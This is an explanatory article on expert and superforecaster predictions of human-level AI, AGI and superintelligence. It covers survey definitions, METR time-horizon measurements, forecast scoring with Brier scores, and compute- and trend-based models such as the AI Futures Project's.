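# Expert forecasts of superintelligence and mass automation, and how they have held up

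## The terms forecasters use and how a forecast is scored

AI forecasters try to predict when machines will reach specified levels of ability, above all the ability to do everything people do for a living. Researchers have published such predictions since the 1960s. Survey teams now poll thousands of AI researchers, professional forecasters work on the same questions, and governments and companies use the answers to plan. The answers differ by decades. Part of the difference comes from disagreement about the technology, but a good deal of it arises because people are predicting different events.

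### The milestones

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has asked researchers about high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) says HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a very high bar, because a machine fails it if it beats people at only 99% of tasks, or beats them at everything but costs twice as much. AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore work where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

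Some people use HLMI to mean something much easier to achieve. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) recounts how the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled 170 people working in AI. Their definition only required HLMI to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, regardless of cost.

ESPAI also asks about the full automation of labour (FAOL), when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the job better and more cheaply than people. Respondents put FAOL decades later than HLMI, even though the two sound similar, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts differ so much.

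Both definitions concern what machines can do, which is easy to confuse with what they have replaced. Take surgeons, one of four occupations that ESPAI asks about by name. Suppose a laboratory builds a machine that does a surgeon's every task: it examines the patient, decides whether to operate, cuts, copes with the bleeding nobody expected and handles the follow-up, all with better results and at lower cost. Now suppose that one country's law still requires a licensed human in the operating theatre, that its hospitals have no money for new equipment, and that all its surgeons keep their jobs. By the ESPAI definition, surgery is already fully automatable. The country's employment figures show no change at all. A computer scientist who predicted machine surgery by 2035 and an economist who predicted no job losses among surgeons before 2050 could both be right. (HLMI would still be some way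 off if the machine could not also wire a house.)

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), separates three stages: a capability exists somewhere, organisations deploy it, and society measurably changes. The distinction is useful but easy to miss. The same report describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, although the survey's wording rules out that requirement. Grace and colleagues suspect that some of their respondents made the same mistake.

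Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most loosely defined of the common terms. It roughly means AI that matches or beats skilled people across most intellectual work, but every survey and forecasting site sets its own threshold, so a forecast date for AGI means very little without the threshold used. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions and mostly use one that requires AI to perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Another compares AI with a well-educated adult on ten kinds of cognitive ability, and by that measure GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. The forecasting site Metaculus needs criteria that someone can check, and the ones it uses set a lower bar than many other definitions.

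Superintelligence is a milestone beyond HLMI and means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every intellectual domain. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines it slightly differently, as machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions", where "vastly better" means vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. By this definition, machines with only human skill would qualify if they cost almost nothing to run. How long it takes to get from HLMI to superintelligence is a separate forecasting question.

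A narrow system is built for a single kind of task, such as reading X-rays or ranking job applicants. The term refers to the system's range, not its skill, so a program that reads X-rays better than every radiologist can still be narrow. Much of the argument over priorities concerns near-term failures, which are harms such as errors, bias, accidents and misuse from systems that are already in use or soon will be. Both narrow systems and general-purpose chatbots can cause these harms.

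### What a time horizon measures

To follow progress towards those milestones, many forecasters now rely on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time a person needed. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. For OpenAI's o3 that was around 110 minutes, and the figure for the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

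The curve has two parameters. If t is the human time for a task and p the model's chance of success, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% horizon is the t for which log₂(t) = a/b. When p is 80%, the left side is about 1.39 (using natural logarithms), so the 80% horizon is 1.39/b doublings below the 50% one. With a made-up b of 0.7, the gap is about two doublings, so a model with a four-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of about one hour at 80%.

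A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert four hours, and it usually finishes much faster than the expert would. That rate is an average across tasks, so the model may solve some every time and fail others every time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the problem, so they are closer to the hours a new contractor would need than to those of an employee who knows the code.

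The measurements are also rough. A METR note (2026) by one of the measure's main authors gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Horizons on visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted the data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Their fit suggests that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

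By spring 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for METR's tasks, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided an update with a new set of tasks. Leading models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The models did worse at work that calls for judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

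Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own in-house work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This is one commentator's calculation, and horizons were bound to be shorter on messy office work than on tidy, automatically graded tasks. Still, the gap is a good reason not to assume that a model with a one-week horizon can do a week of someone's actual job.

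### How a forecast states a date

A careful forecast of timing gives, for each future year, the probability that the event will have happened by then. Plotted by year, these probabilities form a curve that never falls, because an event that has happened by 2035 has also happened by 2040. Forecasters usually quote three points on the curve, the years by which they think the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The 50% year is called the median date.

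Survey teams build the curve from a few answers per person. In ESPAI, half the respondents give the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, while the other half give the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The format affects the answers. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and then averages the curves. The team recorded answers of "never" as 100 million years.

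A group's median date can therefore be one that none of its members would give. If one researcher thinks HLMI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2047 and another thinks 10%, their average is 50%, so their joint median date is 2047, though neither thinks the chance is 50%.

The median date for HLMI in the 2023 survey was 2047, which means a 50% chance of arrival by 2047 and a 50% chance of arrival later or never. News stories tend to shorten this kind of result to "experts expect it in 2047", which leaves out how early HLMI might arrive. The same forecast gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2027, about four years after the respondents answered. Anyone who takes the median to mean that HLMI won't arrive before the late 2040s is ignoring half of the forecast. If 2027 ends without HLMI, the forecast has not failed. Removing the 10% leaves 90 percentage points, of which 40 fall before 2047, so the chance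 of arrival by 2047 becomes 44% for anyone who has learned nothing else in the meantime.

Forecasts can also be conditional. Respondents to the HLMI question had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL question did not include this condition. A world war that halted research would therefore void the HLMI forecast rather than prove it wrong. The condition also means that the unconditional chance of HLMI is probably lower than the published one. For example, if there were a 20% chance of such a disruption, and it would cut the chance of HLMI by 2047 from 50% to 20%, the overall chance would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 44%. These inputs are invented, but anyone planning for the real world has to make a similar adjustment.

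### Calibration and the Brier score

A single outcome rarely proves a probability wrong. If a forecaster gives something a 10% chance and it happens, the forecast may have been bad, or this may have been the one time in ten. Judging a forecaster therefore takes many forecasts. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and so on.

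Calibration alone is a weak test of a forecaster. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, also measures how well a forecaster distinguishes wet days from dry ones. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better.

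| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 50% (a coin flip) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For an event that happens, the 5% forecast scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025, a very poor score, and the coin flip does better than either of the others. Over many questions the ranking can reverse. Suppose two people each forecast twenty events, one of which happens. The person who said 5% every time averages 0.0475, the person who said 40% every time averages 0.17, and the coin flip stays at 0.25. Anyone who looked only at the one event that happened would pick the wrong forecaster, and readers can make the same mistake when a surprising AI result makes an old forecast look foolish.

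Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster cannot control the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q.

### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

To score a curve, one splits it into yes-or-no questions, such as whether HLMI will arrive by the end of 2027. A forecast of 10% on that question will score 0.01 if the answer is no and 0.81 if it is yes. The same question for 2050 has no score in 2026, because it can't be scored until HLMI arrives or 2050 ends. Sarma and colleagues point out that no forecaster has a track record on AGI, because it is a one-time event that has not occurred.

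The closest substitute is to score the same people on milestones that come due sooner. The 2023 ESPAI respondents, for instance, also gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. Forecasts like this can be scored within a few years. But someone who is well calibrated on next year's benchmark results may still be very poor at forecasting a vaguely defined event decades away.

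Repeated surveys offer another check on forecasts. Forecasters who use their evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they would already have made it. When a group's dates keep moving the same way, the group probably gave too little weight to something earlier. A single jump is harder to interpret. The ESPAI median date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023, which could reflect learning or only excitement about ChatGPT. The 2023 survey also drew on more conferences, though Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the two original conferences held much the same views as everyone else.

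A forecast can also be judged by its reasoning. If it comes from an explicit model, critics can change one assumption at a time and see how the date changes. The METR note does this for a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which assumes that time horizons will grow at an accelerating rate. One parameter sets how sharply the growth accelerates, and there is little data to estimate it from. Changing its value can change the model's date for the first AI that can fully automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

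## What surveys and expert panels have predicted

Most published dates for human-level AI come from asking a group of people when they expect it and combining their answers, rather than from a model. The British AI researcher Donald Michie did this in 1972 and published the results a year later. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence how long it would take to build a computing system as intelligent as an adult human. They could choose 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50 years. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Michie did not ask for probabilities, so it is hard to tell what anyone meant. Someone who chose 50 might have been fairly confident about the 2020s, or might have expected it to take a long time but been reluctant to choose "more than 50".

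### Polls of particular groups

Forty years later, in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom did ask for probabilities. They wrote to four groups and asked each person for the years by which HLMI, by their less demanding definition, had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a reissue of their original paper, gives the median answers by group.

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
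|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The headline date of 2040 largely reflects the views of people at the AGI conferences, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies. Every other group had a median between 2048 and 2050. People who think AGI is far off don't usually attend conferences about it, so 2050 is probably a fairer summary of what AI researchers thought at the time. The evidence for that date is also weak, since only 29 of the 100 most-cited researchers replied.

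The choice of average affects the forecast even more than the mix of people surveyed. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000, and a few very late answers pulled the mean year for a 50% chance to 2081, four decades after the median. Another seven respondents ticked "never".

Müller and Bostrom also asked how quickly superintelligence, which they described as machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions, would follow HLMI. The median respondent in 2013 did not expect a sudden leap, giving a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI and a 75% chance within thirty. The most-cited researchers gave lower medians of 5% and 50%. Combining the overall medians gives at least a 37% chance of superintelligence by 2070 (0.5 × 0.75), if the length of the gap doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives.

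### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts dealt with the sampling problem by writing to everyone in a defined population. For the first ESPAI, in 2016, its team contacted all 1,634 authors it could reach from the previous year's NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The team went back to authors from the same two conferences in 2022, and in 2023 it added four more publication venues. These are the combined forecasts:

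| Round | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | – | 2060 | – | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

Much of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL columns comes from how people read the two questions. But even the 2016 HLMI dates were later than those Müller and Bostrom had collected, which makes sense because AI Impacts used a much more demanding definition.

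In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 65% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their career than in the first, and only 11% said the reverse. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years.

Two other teams ran surveys before AI Impacts returned to the question. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues polled 165 people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. The median respondent saw a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of the tasks people are paid for by 2043, and 99% of those tasks by 2068. As in Müller and Bostrom's poll, forecasts varied by venue. People at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than people at the two general AI conferences.

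Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from leading machine learning conferences in late 2019. About 17% of the roughly 3,000 people they contacted took part. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is 17 years later than the 2018 forecast for a fairly similar threshold, so taking the date from a single poll of this period at face value could easily be misleading.

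Zhang's team also resurveyed some people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI. This group's combined date for HLMI moved from 2062 in 2016 to 2076 three years later. The group was small and the change could be chance, but this is one of the few cases where a research team asked the same researchers for a date twice. The field grew more worried over the same years, so researchers evidently did not need to think that powerful AI was close to want more work on making it safe. In the 2019 survey, 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to get a higher priority, according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), compared with 47% in the 2016 ESPAI.

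### How far the dates moved

When AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022, the researchers' combined date for HLMI was only a year or two earlier than in 2016, even though GPT-3 and AlphaFold had both arrived in between. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), the first report on that round, put the date at 2059, which AI Impacts later corrected to 2060. The report noted that the expected wait had shrunk by about eight years since 2016, from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years were the time between the surveys.

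The thirteen-year jump came over the next fourteen months and cut the expected wait from 38 years to 24.

The dates for FAOL moved further and less consistently than those for HLMI, going 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023. Part of the reason is that the forecast probability of FAOL rises slowly. In 2023 the combined probability took 79 years to climb from 10% to 50%, or about half a percentage point a year. At that rate, if everyone became five points more confident, the median date would move about ten years earlier. HLMI climbed the same 40 points in only 20 years, so the same change of opinion would move its date by two or three years. A 48-year move in a date more than a century away may therefore reflect a smaller change of opinion than it seems to.

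The early end of the HLMI forecast hardly moved. In 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025, and in 2023 they gave it a 10% chance by 2027. The 10% date thus moved two years later, while the median moved fourteen years earlier. The 2023 respondents thought HLMI in the 2040s was much more likely than the 2016 respondents had, but they still put the 10% date a few years away.

Some of the precision in these dates is also an artefact of the arithmetic, since the choice of method alone can shift a date by two decades. When AI Impacts asked in 2016 when FAOL would have a 50% chance of having happened, the median answer was 100 years, or 2116. The published date of 2138 comes from AI Impacts' averaged curves. (The combined date from 2023 is also 2116, but this is a coincidence.)

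AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data, tests several of these choices. Allowing more flexible curves than the gamma distribution made very little difference. Taking the median of people's probabilities instead of the mean made a large difference, but Adamczewski had very low confidence that it was an improvement. It isn't obvious which is right, because the mean gives weight to people with extreme views, who might be well informed, while the median ignores how extreme those views are.

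Adamczewski also pooled the answers on tasks and occupations, and suggested reporting them in a way that shows how much the experts disagreed. The median expert thought that full automation was 20% likely to be feasible by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. For 2048, a quarter of the experts put the chance below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%. That difference is large enough to determine whether someone could reasonably ignore the subject when planning a career.

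AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and got 1,580 responses. It published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The phrase "sooner than we thought" suggests that expected dates kept moving earlier. AI Impacts had said it planned to use Adamczewski's code for later rounds, so anyone comparing dates from two rounds should first check that the same method produced both.

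### Superforecasters and standing panels

Machine learning researchers know the technology, but few have practice at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, has tried to include skilled forecasters as well. In the summer and autumn of 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks made forecasts and then tried to persuade each other. One question was when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave this about a 21% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2100. A straight line between those points reaches 50% in the late 2070s, well after the ESPAI date from the same summer. The AI experts in the tournament expected AGI sooner than the superforecasters did.

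Other people with good forecasting records disagreed with the superforecasters. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a small group known for winning forecasting competitions, published a 63% chance of AGI by 2050, three times the superforecasters' figure. Their estimates for 2100 were close, at 81% for Samotsvety and 75% for the superforecasters. At the end of October 2022, Metaculus users gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2040, and of a weaker version by 2028. Each group used its own definition, which explains some of the gap, but people with strong records on elections and wars evidently still disagree about AGI in the next thirty years.

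The institute's newer project, LEAP, surveys a fixed panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel, which started with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists. Unlike the ESPAI respondents, many of them are not AI researchers, and some study labour markets and government policy.

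For the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
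- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed, rather than directly forecasting whether it would exist. The median expert said 80%, as did superforecasters. Panelists then gave a date, assuming this happens. The median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. A reader's comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025) had criticised how the institute reported a similar earlier question, and the institute changed its wording.

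It is tempting to read this as "experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050", but the dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Multiplying each probability by 0.8 puts it back:

| Year | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall 50% date is therefore closer to 2057. This estimate is rough, because the medians come from separate questions and may not reflect the same person's views, but it is a better comparison for the 2023 ESPAI's date of 2047, which already accounted for the possibility of "never".

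The LEAP experts gave a later date than the ESPAI respondents, even though LEAP's AGI is on most counts an easier target than HLMI. It doesn't have to do physical work such as fixing a boiler, may fail at a tenth of the tasks in an office job and can cost several times as much as a person. The LEAP experts also answered two and a half years later, when AI systems were much better. The most likely explanation is that the two groups have different backgrounds. Economists and policy researchers may see obstacles that machine learning researchers overlook, or may know less about how fast the technology is moving. The requirement that half the panel agree could also add a few years, because people can keep arguing about whether a system qualifies long after it goes on sale.

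LEAP shows how views change better than the AI Impacts surveys do, because it questions the same people repeatedly. Most respondents in each AI Impacts round are new, so the forecast date can shift because different people replied. In summer 2025, LEAP asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. It repeated the question in wave 8, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

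The averages changed modestly over nine months of new model releases, but most participants barely changed their forecasts. About 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast. Of the rest, 15% raised theirs and 11% lowered theirs.

Superforecasters seem to expect AGI much sooner than they did in 2022. In the tournament they gave it about a 21% chance by 2050, while in wave 8 the overall chance works out at about 40% by 2047. The definitions differ, so the size of the change can't be measured precisely, but a group that was once far more sceptical than AI specialists now expects AGI slightly sooner than LEAP's experts do. Wave 8 is also seven months old, and Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that several forecasters had since moved their dates earlier.

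### Why respondents expect it to take decades

The surveys give many dates but less of the reasoning behind them. Some of that reasoning can be inferred from how respondents answered related questions.

One reason is that the last few tasks look much harder than the rest. Gruetzemacher's respondents thought AI could already do about a fifth of paid tasks in 2018. They expected it to reach 90% within 25 years, and 99% within another 25. Anyone who thinks this way will give a late date for HLMI, which requires AI to do every task, even if they expect AI to transform most offices much sooner.

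LEAP's panelists seem to hold a similar view. They forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time on METR's software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. For AGI, even assuming it arrives this century, they said 2050 and 2047. So they expect a gap of roughly twenty years between AI that can usually complete a day's programming task and AI that can do nearly all office work. That gap is hard to reconcile with the view that AI good at programming would quickly solve the remaining problems.

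Respondents to the 2016 ESPAI were mostly skeptical of an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts described the argument that AI will take over nearly all research and development, creating a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Half the respondents put the chance that this argument was broadly correct at 40% or lower, and only 29% put it above 60%. Without such a feedback loop, researchers have to solve each remaining problem at about the usual speed.

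Many researchers also doubt that current methods are enough. In 2025 a panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, published a poll of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. We can't infer a date from this, because a researcher could think that scaling will fail and still expect someone to find the missing idea by 2032. The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time. An AI agent that works for hours, runs code and checks its own results has a language model inside it, and researchers could easily disagree about whether it is a scaled-up version of the old approach or a new one.

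### The case for relying on surveys

A survey with a broad sample at least shows how unusual an opinion is, and supporters of surveys can point out that the usual alternative is to listen to whoever is loudest. People who choose to devote their lives to AGI tend to think it is near. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk gave a median AGI date of 2033. Two months later, LEAP's experts gave 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century at all. The summit's attendees may turn out to be right, but their view is not representative of the field.

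AI Impacts' 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%, which may seem low, and the quality of the sample depends on who replied. AI Impacts defends the rate in its *FAQ*. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but lower rates for large mailings, with about 10% expected when more than 20,000 people are contacted. AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers. It paid people to take part, sent many reminders and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that those with strong feelings about AI risk would have no special reason to reply. Some 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. A later survey of AI researchers was 53% larger, but had a response rate of only 4%.

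Most of AI Impacts' checks for bias concern its questions about human extinction, where critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to respond. For dates, the most useful check is where people studied. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average person contacted, and they expected HLMI earlier. In 2016, Asian respondents expected HLMI in about 30 years and North Americans in about 74. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a somewhat earlier date in 2023. Sarma and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. AI researchers do seem likely to be more optimistic about it than scientists or economists in general, and surveying more of them would not fix that bias.

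Another argument for surveys is that individual errors cancel out when someone averages them. This is true only if the errors are independent. Suppose each forecaster's error has a typical size (standard deviation) of σ, and the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ. For n forecasters, the typical error of the average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If respondents' errors are independent, averaging 2,778 forecasts makes the typical error about 53 times smaller than one person's. With a hypothetical correlation of 0.2 between errors, the average's typical error is still 45% of one person's. A panel of 25 people would get it down to 48%, so the other 2,753 respondents would reduce the error very little.

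AI researchers read the same papers, use the same models and watch the same demonstrations, so their errors are surely correlated. The thirteen-year jump in 2023 looks like thousands of people reacting to the same few events. More directly, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts of the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred. If the groups err in the same direction, averaging their forecasts doesn't remove the error. A large survey is valuable as a precise measurement of what researchers believe, but its size is very little evidence that they are right.

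Respondents to a broad survey also have less money at stake than the people who run AI companies. A chief executive who says AGI is two years away may be trying to raise money for a data centre, while an academic in a sample of thousands gains nothing by naming an early date. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the executive, but it doesn't show that the executive is wrong. In Todd's scoring, the company leaders were only a little too optimistic.

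AI Impacts says there is little reason to think its surveys' forecasts are highly reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates that call for more careful analysis. Its main argument for using them is that policymakers have to guess anyway. A government that decides to wait ten years before preparing for mass automation is betting that nothing drastic will happen in the meantime, even if it hasn't estimated the probability.

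## The view that superintelligence is a few years away

People who expect superintelligence within a few years think AI only needs to master one job, AI research. A company with AI that good could run a vast number of copies and set them to work on whatever AI still does badly. People who hold this view therefore don't think human researchers will have to close the twenty-year gap that LEAP's experts see between automated programming and automated office work.

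The argument relies largely on the number of copies of an AI that could do research. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research institute GovAI, estimates that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. If AI still lacked an ability that would take people a decade to develop, a workforce of that size might develop it much sooner.

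People who hold this view also point out that AI has already passed many supposed barriers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now works on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, makes this argument about deep learning in the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). He takes two remaining limits seriously: AI systems don't keep learning while they work, and they need far more data than people do. But he isn't sure that either limit must be overcome before AI research can be automated. Companies might get round both by training on a huge variety of long tasks and updating their models often.

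### Forecasts from computing power

Earlier models measured progress by computing power. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to a human brain, and when that much would be available. Cotra counted better algorithms as extra computing power, since halving the calculations a program needs is as good as doubling the chips. Forecasters call the combined quantity effective compute. Cotra's median forecast for "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as big an impact as the Industrial Revolution, was 2050. Two years later Cotra moved it to about 2040.

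Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model kept this way of estimating the requirement and added a feedback loop. Davidson divided AI research into many tasks and let AI take over more of them as it improved. This automation speeds up work on algorithms, which raises effective compute and lets AI take over still more tasks. With Davidson's own settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then both improved faster than he had assumed. According to the AI Futures Project, the same model with newer data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier.

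Both models rest on a comparison with the brain, which may be a poor guide to how much computation AI needs. The AI Futures Project thinks the trend in AI capabilities now gives forecasters better evidence.

### How the AI Futures Project builds a forecast

The project's original method starts from METR's time horizons for software tasks. The forecasters then choose the horizon at which AI could take over all of a company's coding. They call an AI at that level an Automated Coder, meaning that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. If the trend kept its present pace, simple arithmetic would give the date when AI reaches that horizon.

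The forecasters expect the pace to change. Companies may run short of chips, money, energy or people to hire, which would slow progress, while AI that helps with research would speed it up. The forecasters also suspect that each doubling of the time horizon will come faster than the last, even without help from AI. They reason that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, so its horizon will have no upper limit. A horizon that grows at a steady exponential rate always stays finite, so the curve must become vertical at some point.

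Coding is only part of AI research. Researchers also have to choose which experiments to run and interpret the results, a skill the project calls research taste. Taste matters because computing power is scarce, and a company with unlimited free programmers would soon have more experiments ready than it could run. The second stage of the model therefore estimates how long AI will take to match the taste of the best human researcher. An AI that reaches that point is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

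In the third stage, the question is whether AI research keeps getting faster. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, but AI also gets better at finding them. Suppose the first doubling of research speed takes T months, and each later doubling takes b times as long as the one before. If b is below 1, all the doublings together take a finite time:

T / (1 − b)

If b is 0.7, as in the project's April 2025 model, and the first doubling takes six months (a number made up for illustration), research would reach its limit, whatever that is, within 20 months. If b is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last unless companies add more chips. In the December 2025 model, b was about 1.2 in the median case, counting only improvements in research taste, and it was below 1 in 38% of simulations.

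So in the project's median case at the time, better research taste alone would not cause runaway progress, though growth in computing power could still bring AI to superintelligence. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within three years, and a 30% chance that it would take less than one.

The forecasters run the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, then adjust the result using their judgment. They acknowledge that many inputs are intuitive guesses.

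### One extrapolation, worked through

On 8 May 2026 METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted. The longest 80% time horizon rose from 1.5 hours to about 3.1. Suppose that coding counts as automated once AI can do a task that takes a person a full work-year, or 2,000 hours, with 80% success. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(2,000 / 3.1) ≈ 9.3

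At four months per doubling, this takes about 37 months, or until mid-2029. Four months is already much shorter than the long-run doubling time of seven months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A date before 2029 would require even faster doubling or a lower threshold.

| Threshold (80% success) | Doublings from 3.1 hours | Date at 4 months each | Date at 7 months each |
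|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 5.7 | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| One work-year | 9.3 | Mid-2029 | Autumn 2031 |
| Three work-years | 10.9 | Around the start of 2030 | Autumn 2032 |
| 100 work-years | 16.0 | Autumn 2031 | Autumn 2035 |

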